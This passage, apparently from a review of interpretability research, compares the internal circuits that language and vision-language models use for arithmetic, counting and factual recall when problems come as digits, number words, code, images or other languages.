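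Back-patching gives the image tokens extra processing, which could help regardless of how text-like they are. As a control, the researchers applied it to the text prompts, which gain nothing from alignment with text. The text prompts improved less than the image prompts in about 79% of cases. This control is weaker than it looks because several text tasks had almost no room to improve. For example, Qwen and Gemma already solved 99% of the arithmetic. The reported gain is probably also somewhat inflated, since it uses the best of hundreds of layer combinations for each model and task.

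*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested back-patching on different models and found less benefit. The researchers asked 14 vision-language models for facts about things in pictures, such as the country where a glacier lies, and discarded every picture whose subject the model couldn't identify. Eleven of the models still recalled fewer facts than when the question named the subject in text.

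In the text-only models, early MLP blocks at the name's position help retrieve the facts. Three models from the LLaVA family recognized the pictured object only in the middle layers, which come after those blocks. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognized it early, used much the same layers for both formats, and lost little or no accuracy. A model can therefore use the retrieval circuit for pictures, but only if it recognizes the object early enough.

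Venhoff and colleagues then tested questions that the LLaVA models failed and the text-only models answered correctly. Copying the text-only model's early MLP outputs into well-chosen positions fixed 35% of these failures, compared with 16% for random positions and 13% for back-patching. Nikankin and colleagues also saw only small gains from back-patching on factual recall, and in two of their models the text control usually did better than the image version. Back-patching may therefore help models read a sum or a mood from a picture but do little for factual recall.

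Studies also disagree about whether images align with text so late. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports alignment in Gemma from the first layer, using synthetic images built to match the representation of a word. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) found that image activations in PaliGemma-3B change so little between layers that copying early ones into late layers barely affected the output. Back-patching, which copies late activations into early layers, may therefore do little in that model. Different measures of alignment could explain some of this disagreement, but the gain from back-patching isn't enough to establish why it works.

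Some of the gap between text and images comes from how much working the model writes out, not from these layers. According to *Reading, Not Thinking (2026)*, Qwen3-VL-8B writes an average of 618 characters per answer when a problem is in text, but only 32 when the same text appears as an image. Across the models tested, calculation errors were 1.5 times as common with images, while reasoning and recall errors hardly changed. A model that doesn't write out its working can read a sum correctly and still get it wrong. Nikankin and colleagues asked for single-word answers in both formats, which removes most of the difference in answer length.

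### How much of the later stage is shared

The components at the final position are interchangeable between text and images, which suggests that both formats end in the same computation. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at that position in Gemma4-12B, using only sums that the model solves in both formats. They found 22 directions in the residual stream at layer 43 of 48 that control the answer. When they replaced a run's values along these directions with those from another sum, the model gave the other sum's answer 69–86% of the time.

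The directions differ between text and images. For the same operation, directions learned from one form had only 53.2% as much effect on the other form as that form's own directions. A single rotation and rescaling, fitted on some sums and tested on others, raised this to 91.4%, while random rotations failed. The two forms therefore arrange numbers in the same pattern, but oriented differently. Changing from addition to subtraction mattered less than changing from text to images, since directions learned on one operation kept 77.3% of their effect on the other.

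Juan and colleagues also found that a given change in the number moves the activation only about 0.65 times as far for images as for text. Images would produce a weaker signal if they engaged a shared mechanism less strongly, but the experiment included no failed sums, so it can't link the weaker signal to errors. By layer 43 the model has probably finished most of the calculation, so the result concerns how it holds the answer, and the calculation itself could still differ between images and text.

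*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models (2026)* reports that when Gemma 3 receives a picture of "1+2", some features in its intermediate layers respond to the visual form of "3". Part of the calculation may therefore take place among image-specific components. However, the model may have memorized the visual answer to such an easy sum, so the finding may not extend to harder sums such as 56 + 14.

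Counting provides more direct evidence against a shared later stage. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count characters in text up to 99 but stones on a Go board only up to 49. It counted text perfectly up to 99 but got every board with 50 to 99 stones wrong. In 73.58% of cases, the attention heads it needed for text and for boards didn't overlap at all. A simple classifier could still detect each stone from the image encoder's output, and the model was often right about whether a board and a string of text had equal counts. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the quantity but can't connect it to the right number word. They see a similar failure in Qwen3-VL-32B, where the counts stay readable through most of the layers.

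That would put the failure in the stages after reading, where Nikankin and colleagues found the most sharing. The evidence is mixed. The classifier labels each position on the board and the researchers add up the labels, so this shows that the model encodes the stones but not that it has counted them. The comparison task is better evidence of a count, because accuracy stayed above 70% for boards with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing gives 50%, although it began to fall midway through that range. The language part of the small model also has only two layers. Both studies may be right about their own cases, since Nikankin and colleagues used at most seven objects and models that mostly counted them correctly. A shared final stage may cover only the quantities for which training has linked pictures to number words.

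For arithmetic in text, the evidence that models read each format separately but share a later stage is more indirect. The stories and programs in these experiments all gave their numbers as digits or letters, and none used a number word like "forty-four", whose tokens have to merge into one value before a head can carry it to the final position. De Varda and colleagues cite earlier work in which models mapped numeric and verbal arithmetic into a shared intermediate space, which would let the same later layers use both. Exchanging parts of the digit and number-word circuits, as Nikankin and colleagues did for text and images, would test whether the later layers do use both.

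## Computing the answer: neurons shared by symbols, words and code

After attention brings the operands and the operation to the final position, the MLP blocks there compute the answer. If each format had its own neurons for this step, a model could read a word problem correctly and still add the numbers incorrectly. Researchers have therefore studied how MLP neurons add and whether the same neurons do it in every format.

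### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined these neurons in two Llama-3 models and two older models, using problems such as `226 - 68 =`. They found neither the digit-by-digit method that children learn nor a memorized table of answers. Instead, the models combine many neurons that each apply a crude rule, which the researchers call a bag of heuristics. The main types of rule are:

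- range: a number lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180
- remainder: a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5
- digit pattern: a number has a certain digit in a certain place, such as a 6 in the tens place
- identical operands: the two operands are equal

The first three can apply to an operand or to the result. In Llama-3-8B, the example works roughly like this:

1. The first MLP block adds information about each number at that number's own position. One neuron responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68.
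2. Attention heads copy this information to the final position.
3. From layer 16 on, neurons at the final position respond to properties of the operands or the result. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. It doesn't need the exact answer, because the rough sizes of 226 and 68 are enough to place the result in the range.
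4. Other neurons raise the logits of other sets of numbers. The right answer, 158, belongs to more of these sets than any other number does.

The table shows how this vote can single out one number. The first rule comes from the real neuron in layer 24, and the other two are made up. For simplicity, every vote counts as 1.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
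| Result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Together, the three rules identify 158, though no single rule does. If the last neuron did not activate, 157 and 158 would tie, and the model could answer 157.

Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons per layer to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operator, and they could match 91% of those neurons to at least one rule. When they ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and fell less on other problems. They also used each problem's operands and answer to predict which neurons would matter for it. Ablating those neurons reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

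They then compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B solved with 50 that it failed. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules didn't explain the errors. But the neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. Some difference is expected, since the right answer had the highest logit only in the solved group. Still, this suggests that weak activation of the usual neurons can cause failures even when the format stays the same.

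The neurons also depend on the operator, but the sets for different operators overlap. The overlap averaged 0.54 across pairs of the four operators, compared with about 0.007 for random sets of the same size, so many of these neurons help with several kinds of arithmetic.

### Addition with remainders

A later study found more structure in how a model uses remainders. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on, and adds each kind of remainder separately. For 6 + 8:

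- dividing by 2 leaves 0 and 0, which add to 0
- dividing by 5 leaves 1 and 3, which add to 4
- dividing by 10 leaves 6 and 8, which add to 14 and leave 4

These remainders fit 14, but also 4 and 24. Remainders after division by 100 can tell the three numbers apart. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, reports in its summary *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the addition takes place in layer 18. Individual neurons there fire in similar patterns for ordinary sums, days and months.

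This account is compatible with many of the neurons in the bag of heuristics, since a neuron that detects a remainder could be part of such a system. The two accounts differ over whether the neurons form an organized method or a loose collection of rules. Changing the output of the addition step changed which month the model named, but the researchers had to amplify the signal to many times its natural size, so it is unclear how much of the normal calculation depends on that signal.

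A model can use the same addition mechanism for a question in words as for `7 + 9`. This makes it less plausible that questions in words always require a separate mechanism, at least for small numbers.

### Finding the neurons that three formats share

Naganna and colleagues tested whether symbols, Python code and word problems use the same heuristic neurons. Their models are sensitive to format, as their results on the 2,520 eligible multiplication problems show:

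| Model | Accuracy, symbols | Accuracy, code | Accuracy, word problems | Layer where the answer becomes decodable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% | 19 in all three formats |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% | 18 in all three formats |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% | 14 in all three formats |

All three models did best with code, so plain symbols are not always the easiest format.

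The last column comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the answer from the residual stream. The researchers trained a probe for each layer and format, using all four operators, and called the answer decodable at the first layer where accuracy on new problems exceeded 50%. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy peaked at 92–97% in later layers. The matching layers suggest that the model computes the answer at a similar depth in each format, but they don't show that the formats represent the answer in the same way, because each format had its own probe.

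They identified the important neurons separately for each operator and format:

1. Select 200 problems that the model answers correctly. Use 100 to find the neurons and save the other 100 for testing.
2. Shortlist late-layer neurons at the final position with attribution patching, then patch each one with its activation on a problem with a different answer.
3. Rank the neurons by their average effect on the output and keep the top 200 per layer.

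Let *r* be the right answer and *r′* the other problem's answer. If *P* is a probability before patching and *P\** the probability afterwards, a neuron's effect is

effect = ½ [(*P\**(*r′*) − *P*(*r′*)) / *P*(*r′*) + (*P*(*r*) − *P\**(*r*)) / *P\**(*r*)]

If patching halves the probability of the right answer and doubles that of the other answer, *r′*, both terms equal 1, and so does the effect. Because the formula uses relative changes, a neuron can score high if patching it raises the probability of *r′* from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though the model would still almost never give that answer.

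Naganna and colleagues then varied the number of top neurons they took from each layer. The overlap among all three formats peaked at about 50–100 neurons per layer and fell as they included more. If the formats shared only a large pool of general-purpose neurons, the overlap should have kept rising. The peak suggests that the most important neurons form a shared core, while lower-ranked neurons differ more between formats.

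For addition in Llama-3-8B, symbols, words and code shared 784 neurons, or about 49 per layer. If these came from the top 200 in each layer, about a quarter of each format's important neurons were common to all three. Three random lists of 200 neurons from a layer would have almost none in common.

### Keeping or removing the shared neurons

To test whether the shared neurons are enough to produce the answer, Naganna and colleagues kept them and replaced every other late MLP neuron with its average activation. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when they built the shared set from the top 100–500 neurons per layer. They kept fewer neurons than that, because each had to appear in the lists for all three formats. Faithfulness rose more gradually for multiplication and division. In every case, the shared neurons did better than random sets of the same size.

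That comparison matters because faithfulness is hard to interpret on its own here. The researchers defined a score of 0 as the result of ablating every attention head and MLP neuron, but the test left attention and the earlier layers intact, so even an empty set of late neurons might score above 0. The score also uses the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so it can be high even when the model answers wrongly. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 18 and a wrong answer has 20, the ratio is 0.9. If the ratio is 0.5 with everything ablated, faithfulness would be (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

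They also did the reverse, ablating only the shared neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly in all three formats, while ablating an equal number of random neurons had little effect. This is strong evidence that word problems do not bypass the neurons that matter for symbols.

Some harm in every format was likely, though, because the researchers had selected neurons that already mattered in each one. A useful further test would be to ablate the neurons found only in word problems. If that harmed performance on word problems but not on symbolic ones, the model would also have some format-specific neurons at this stage.

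Both tests left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient to compute the answer only when the rest of the model supplies the right operands.

The researchers also identified the neurons using only problems that the models solved, which excludes almost four-fifths of the multiplication problems in symbols for Llama-3.2-1B. The results show that successful calculations in different formats use many of the same neurons, but the model may not use them in the same way when it fails. The separate experiment that copies these neurons' activations into failed runs addresses this more directly.

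### Whether the shared neurons do the same job

A neuron could matter in every format but respond to different properties in each. To check this, Naganna and colleagues used Nikankin and colleagues' method to assign the shared neurons to families of rules, such as "result range" or "operand remainder", separately for each format. A neuron can belong to several families.

Suppose a neuron belongs to the families "result range" and "result pattern" in symbols and code, and to those two plus "result remainder" in word problems. The overlap between its sets of families is 1 for symbols and code and 2/3 for each of the other two pairs, an average of 0.78. But the neuron isn't an exact match, because the three sets aren't identical. The average pairwise overlap can therefore be 0.75 in Llama-3-8B even though only 30.6% of neurons match exactly, averaged over the four operators.

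| Operator | Exact match | Exact match by chance | Pairwise overlap | Pairwise overlap in the chance test | Pairwise overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The chance figures come from shuffling the family labels among neurons. For some operators, Naganna and colleagues report a lower observed overlap in this test and don't explain the difference. Agreement was well above chance for every operator, but much of the overlap for multiplication would occur by chance, because a typical neuron there probably belongs to many families. Exact matches are more informative for multiplication, because they are eight times as common as expected by chance.

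Even an exact match doesn't mean that a neuron follows the same rule in each format. "Result range" covers every range, so a neuron that responds to results of 150–180 in symbols and 200–230 in word problems would still match. However, its role can change only so much, because its output vector is fixed. If that vector favours numbers from 150 to 180, the neuron can't promote 200–230 in another format, although it may fire at the wrong time. "Shared function" therefore means that many neurons respond to similar kinds of numerical property in each format, though when they respond differs somewhat.

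The method also assigned no family to 24% of the shared neurons for addition and 45% of those for division. Agreement was weaker in smaller models, with average exact-match rates of 23% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 17% in the 1-billion-parameter one.

The smallest model's addition neurons also received fewer labels for properties of the result, and more for properties of the operands, in word problems than in symbols or code. For example, "result range" labels fell from 92 in symbols to 71 in word problems, while "operand range" labels rose from 78 to 129. This may be because these neurons handle an earlier stage of the calculation when the problem is a story.

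The three formats may also share late neurons because the answer in these experiments is always a numeral. A neuron that promotes "66" would be useful however the model arrived at 66. The answer is already decodable around layer 19 in Llama-3-8B, so some of the shared neurons in later layers may strengthen an existing answer instead of helping to calculate it.

### Number words and spelling out

Kisako and colleagues provide a useful comparison because one of their formats uses number words for both the problem and the answer. Their circuits also include attention and early layers. In five models, they compared circuits for four tasks based on the same expressions:

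- calculate `2 * 12 + 3` and answer "27"
- calculate "two times twelve plus three" and answer "twenty-seven"
- spell out `2 * 12 + 3` in words without calculating it
- convert the words back into symbols without calculating

The two calculation circuits resembled each other, as did the two conversion circuits, so the circuits depended more on the task than on the notation. The table shows accuracy on the two calculation tasks and how faithfully each calculation circuit, containing 2.5% of the model's connections, worked on both.

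| Model | Accuracy: digits | Accuracy: words | Digit circuit on digits | Words circuit on digits | Words circuit on words | Digit circuit on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 85.2% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.8% | 77.2% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 60.0% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
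| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6% | 41.2% | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Qwen3-4B is the most revealing case because its accuracy fell by 32 points when the problems were in words, yet its two circuits were almost interchangeable. Accuracy can therefore differ greatly between formats without a clear difference in which connections matter, as we would expect if the same circuit were in a worse state. Gemma is the main exception, because its words circuit did much worse on digit problems than its digit circuit did.

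However, even the digit circuits had a faithfulness of only about 0.6 on digits in most models. The remaining 0.4 depended on connections outside these circuits, where the formats might differ more.

The experiments also measured only the first token of the answer. For "twenty-seven", that could be just "twenty", so a circuit might score well without getting the last digit right. When the task is to spell out `2 * 12 + 3`, the first token is just "two", which the model can produce by copying the first number. This makes the spelling task much easier than it appears, and may account for some of the difference between its circuit and the calculation circuits. When Kisako and colleagues rescored the Qwen3-8B circuits on complete answers, the results for number-word calculations changed little, but they hadn't searched for new circuits using complete answers.

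Results for Qwen3-8B show how the different tasks compare:

| Circuit found on | Digit sums | Number-word sums | Spelling out | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Number-word sums | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

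The grammar task in the last row serves as a baseline. Its circuit scored 0.24 on digit sums, so a score above 0 does not by itself show that two tasks share a way of calculating. The spelling circuit scored 0.48 on digit sums, well above that baseline, but the digit circuit scored only 0.40 on spelling, compared with 0.98 for spelling's own circuit. Calculation and spelling clearly differ, though less than calculation and grammar do.

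Overlap separates the tasks less clearly than faithfulness does. *大規模言語モデル内における文法回路と計算回路の重なり* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), an earlier study with slightly different tasks, reported an average overlap in four models of 0.27–0.30 between arithmetic circuits and 0.22–0.24 between arithmetic and language circuits. Average cross-task faithfulness differed much more, at 0.67–0.77 between arithmetic tasks and 0.36–0.41 between arithmetic and language tasks.

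Unrelated circuits overlap partly because they rely on many of the same MLP blocks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) found that every circuit it compared, across ten language and reasoning tasks, included every MLP block. The median overlap between different tasks was 0.11, and even two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, reached only 0.43. A moderate overlap can therefore be meaningful, although these figures aren't directly comparable with Kisako and colleagues' because the circuits differed in size.

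Kisako and colleagues also tested whether models identify the order of operations as a separate step. They asked models for the first term to calculate in an expression, such as `2 * 5` in `6 + 2 * 5`. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for this task scored only 0.24 on digit sums, no better than the grammar circuit. The researchers suggest that the model may handle several terms at once, perhaps with heuristics, instead of first deciding which operation to do.

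Word problems fall between calculation and conversion. The word-problem circuit worked as well as the digit circuit on digit sums (0.60) and much better on spelling out (0.77 versus 0.40). This would make sense if a word problem requires both calculation and general processing of numbers in text. But Qwen3-8B solved only 36.8% of these problems, and Llama-3.1-8B only 11.4%. The problems came from GSM-Plus and usually require several steps, unlike Naganna and colleagues' simpler stories. Because the models failed so often, the circuit found on these problems may not be the one they usually use.

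## How strongly the arithmetic circuit is engaged, problem by problem

Most of the circuits compared so far come from problems the models solve. De Varda and colleagues devised a measure of engagement that also applies to problems the models fail.

The test set contains 2,000 sums of two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. Half of the sums require carrying. Each sum appears in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. In Spanish, for example, `44 + 22 =` becomes "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a". Each prompt includes one solved example in the same format. All 13 models did best in digits. None did better in Spanish than in English, or better in Italian than in Spanish.

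### Measuring engagement

Let *x* be a sum and *x′* the same sum with every plus and minus sign flipped. The model answers both, and *ŷ* and *ŷ′* are its own answers, right or wrong. On any prompt *z*, its preference between these two answers is

*m*(*z*) = log *P*(*ŷ* | *z*) − log *P*(*ŷ′* | *z*)

De Varda and colleagues rescale this preference so that it always runs from 0 on the flipped sum to 1 on the original:

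*M*(*z*) = (*m*(*z*) − *m*(*x′*)) / (*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x′*))

Each MLP neuron *i* at the final position then gets the usual attribution score, but with *M* in place of *m* and the gradient measured on *x′*. A problem's engagement is the sum of these scores over the digit circuit *S* (the top 1% of neurons on digit problems):

engagement = Σ score<sub>*i*</sub>, for all *i* in *S*

Suppose a model answers 64 to "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" and 22 to the version with "minus", and *m* is 3 on the plus version and −5 on the minus version, a difference of 8. If the digit circuit's neurons account for 2 of those 8 points, engagement is 2/8, or 0.25, and the correct answer, 66, isn't used in calculating it.

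The researchers dropped every problem where the model gave the same answer to both versions, since there was no preference to explain. This excludes failures where the model ignored the sign.

### Results by language, model and problem

| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy (87.4% in digits) | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Average overlap with the digit circuit | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
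| Correlation between overlap and accuracy, across models | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 (not significant) |
| Median correlation between engagement and success, across problems | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Models in which that correlation is significant | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

Models do better in languages with more overlap, and the order of languages by overlap is the same in every model. But overlap poorly predicts how much accuracy differs between languages. Spanish and Italian have almost the same overlap, yet median accuracy is more than twice as high in Spanish.

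Models whose English circuit overlaps more with their digit circuit also tend to be more accurate in English. This correlation is based on only 13 models, some from the same family, and could have other causes. For instance, a model trained on more number words might have both higher overlap and higher accuracy.

The comparison across problems is more informative because it holds the model and language constant. In every combination of model and language with at least 30 solved problems, engagement was higher on the solved problems than on the failed ones. The correlation is moderate, however, at 0.38, so engagement accounts for about 14% of the variation in success.

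### Why failure is easier to predict than success

When engagement of the arithmetic circuit is low, accuracy is close to zero. Accuracy rises with engagement, but models still get many problems wrong. De Varda and colleagues conclude that their method predicts failure more confidently than success.

One would expect this if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient, since a fully engaged circuit can still receive the wrong numbers.

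Some of the asymmetry also follows from how rarely the models succeed in words. In Italian, predicting failure on every problem would be right about 93% of the time for the median model. The researchers also report that the outcome becomes more uncertain as engagement rises, but uncertainty has to rise whenever accuracy climbs from near zero towards one half. The English result is harder to explain this way, because the median model solves more than a third of the English problems.

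### Checks on the result

Attribution scores are linear estimates, so the researchers repeated the test with activation patching in all 13 models. While a model read the sign-flipped sum, they replaced the digit circuit's activations with those from the original sum in the same format and measured how much of the original preference returned. Models were generally more likely to solve problems where patching restored more of that preference. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 model-language combinations and significant in 32. It was much weaker when the researchers patched the same number of random neurons in each layer.

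They also tested whether engagement helps predict success in Llama-3.1-8B beyond what four simpler predictors already capture. Two were linear probes trained on digit problems to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The other two measured the model's confidence: the average log-probability of its own answer, and the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens.

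Engagement remained a significant predictor with all four in the analysis. In English it accounted for 11.0% of the variation in success, about the same as entropy (11.9%). Entropy accounted for much more than engagement in Spanish (20.4% versus 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% versus 6.0%). Engagement matched or beat both probes in all three languages, but the probes were trained only on digit problems, and a probe trained on word problems might do better. Entropy also takes less computation for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, since it needs one pass through the model and no gradients. Engagement is more useful for working out why an answer is wrong.

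The digit circuit might be a good predictor only because models solve most digit problems. To test this, the researchers built new samples for Llama-3.1-8B in which the model solved exactly 80% of the problems in each format. The circuit from the 1,600 solved digit problems predicted success in words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, but the circuit from the 400 failed ones did not (−0.05 to 0.11). The model may therefore rely on different neurons when it fails, even in digits, although averages over 400 problems are also noisier than averages over 1,600.

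In these balanced samples, each format's circuit predicted success in every format:

- the digit circuit predicted success in words with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38
- the three number-word circuits predicted success in digits with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28
- the number-word circuits predicted success in words with correlations of 0.30 to 0.53, a range that includes each language's prediction of itself

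De Varda and colleagues take this as further evidence for a shared circuit. But even if two circuits shared only a quarter of their neurons, engagement of one could predict the other's success through that quarter alone. Calculating engagement separately for the shared neurons and for those found only in the digit circuit would show how much each group contributes to the prediction.

### What low engagement can mean

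Low engagement doesn't necessarily mean that the digit circuit is weakly active. Because *M* always runs from 0 to 1, engagement measures the circuit's share of the model's preference, not its absolute strength. In this invented example, the contributions to the preference simply add up:

| Case | Push from the digit circuit | Push from everything else | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem in digits | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
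| In words, the digit circuit weakens | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| In words, other components push harder | 6 | 12 | 0.33 |
| In words, everything weakens fourfold | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A weak digit circuit can have the same engagement as a strong one that faces stronger competition. If a circuit weakened along with the rest of the model, its engagement would not reflect the change.

The score also doesn't show what the other components are doing. They might form a second arithmetic circuit, copy a number from the prompt, or output a likely one without calculating it. The patching check confirms that the digit circuit contributes little on many failed problems, but it doesn't show what produced the answer instead.

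The results count against the version of the separate-circuits explanation in which a model has a self-sufficient circuit for number words. Such a model should solve the problems on which that circuit works well, and we would have little reason to expect engagement of the digit circuit to predict success. A model might still solve some problems written in number words with the shared circuit and switch to a worse mechanism on the ones it fails. Comparing the neurons' raw activations on failed problems with their activations on problems written in digits would show whether the activations are weak.

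Harder sums, such as those with three large numbers and a carry, may also lower both engagement and accuracy, whatever the format. The probes probably capture some of this effect, since they learned which digit problems are hard for the model, and engagement still improved the prediction. A more direct test would compare sums of matched size.

Finally, the measurement covers only MLP neurons at the final position. If a model merges "forty-four" into the wrong value, or an attention head delivers the wrong number, the cause lies outside the measured neurons. When an answer takes several tokens, the model also does some of the computation at later positions.

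### Few shared neurons, many shared blocks

An overlap of 0.145 is compatible with Kisako and colleagues' finding that digit and number-word circuits are nearly interchangeable, because their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks rather than individual neurons. The top 1% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is about 4,590 neurons, or 143 per layer if they are evenly spread. Two formats with an overlap of 0.145 would then share only about 36 neurons per layer, but all 32 MLP blocks would still belong to both circuits.

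### Facts recalled in one language and missed in another

Models also answer some factual questions correctly in English but not in other languages. Most of the evidence suggests that they recall facts in an internal form close to English and convert the answer into the language of the question in the last layers. A wrong answer could therefore come from weak engagement of the recall circuit or from faulty translation of its output.

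In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure two kinds of failure in Llama-3.2-3B by asking it questions such as "What is the main religion in Thailand?" in six languages. They used the logit lens to look for the English answer in the middle layers. In 21.7% of the failures, the right English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model didn't convert it into the right word in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the model never formed the right English answer.

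They attribute this larger group to weak engagement. The top token at layer 16 was the word for what the question asks about (such as "religion") for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages. They then averaged activations from prompts with five solved examples, across all languages and kinds of fact. When they injected twice that average at layer 3, the attention heads that matter most for recall in English became more active, and the model recalled more facts.

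To correct translation errors, researchers added the average difference between activations on translation prompts and on recall prompts to the model's activations. When the model had already formed the right English answer, this raised the share of answers it translated correctly from 40% to 68%. The two repairs together raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

These repairs are good evidence that both problems occur, but the 78.3% doesn't measure how often engagement is too weak, because it appears to include facts the model doesn't know in English either. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found that, across 23 models, some regional facts were missing in both English and the local language. A stronger recall signal would not help with such facts, because there is nothing to retrieve.

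Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, avoided this problem by studying only failures on facts that the model recalled in English. They concluded that translation was the main point of failure. When LLaMA2-7B was asked in Chinese for Canada's capital, "Ottawa" emerged in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for "Toronto". On average, the wrong answer overtook the right one in the final layers.

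Replacing the last layers with a linear map fitted to correct answers raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model. This removed only about one error in six, which suggests that poor translation in the last layers isn't the whole explanation. But a linear map is a crude substitute for those layers, and a better substitute might fix more errors.

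Translation matters more when the model has to answer in a language it knows poorly. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate single words between 108 pairs of languages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, faulty conversion into the target language caused most of the failures in 78% of the pairs. They counted the model as having understood a word if any earlier layer produced it in any language other than the source. This generous standard probably inflates the 78% figure. When the source language had little training data, understanding the word was the main obstacle. The task requires no factual recall, so these proportions may not apply to recalling facts.

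A model can also fail because of how it handles the name in the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether 12 models could translate a fact's subject or answer between two languages. When a model couldn't translate either one in either direction, it recalled the fact in both languages less than 10% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B could make at least one of these translations for 99% of facts but recalled only 60% of them in both languages. This resembles arithmetic, where low circuit engagement predicts failure better than high engagement predicts success.

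Adding the English name after the original, as in "フランス (France)", raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 71% to 76%. OLMo-2-13B, which was trained mainly on English, improved more, from 43% to 56%. These failures therefore came at least partly from processing the question, before the models recalled the answer or translated it.

Faulty translation explains about a fifth of the misses in Lu and colleagues' broad sample, and probably a larger share of the misses on facts the model knows in English. The rest come from weak recall, unrecognized names and missing knowledge.

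### When amplification works but the signal isn't weak

Two-step questions show why a successful repair doesn't always identify the cause of a failure. To name the capital of Anna Faris's country, a model first has to identify the country. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian. One attention head attends to information about America in the English run but about Canada in the Italian run.

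About 70% of the ten most important heads were the same across four languages. The failure seems to come from a shared circuit carrying the wrong value, rather than from a weak or separate circuit. Amplifying the neurons for "America" tenfold and suppressing those for "Canada" corrected the answer, but this intervention supplied the missing value directly, so it doesn't show that the "America" signal was originally too weak.

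In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on similar questions. They kept only questions whose separate steps the model could answer in the language being tested, so a failure meant it hadn't combined the steps. They found attention heads that help carry the intermediate answer in all five languages, and others specific to each language. The language-specific sets barely overlapped (0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen), but the researchers had removed the heads common to all languages before choosing these sets, which makes low overlap more likely. Ablating the shared heads did more damage than ablating the language-specific ones in nearly every case.

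Llama and Qwen each answered some questions correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. Doubling the output of the shared heads on these questions corrected 37–52% of the failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, depending on the language. Amplifying random heads corrected an average of 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

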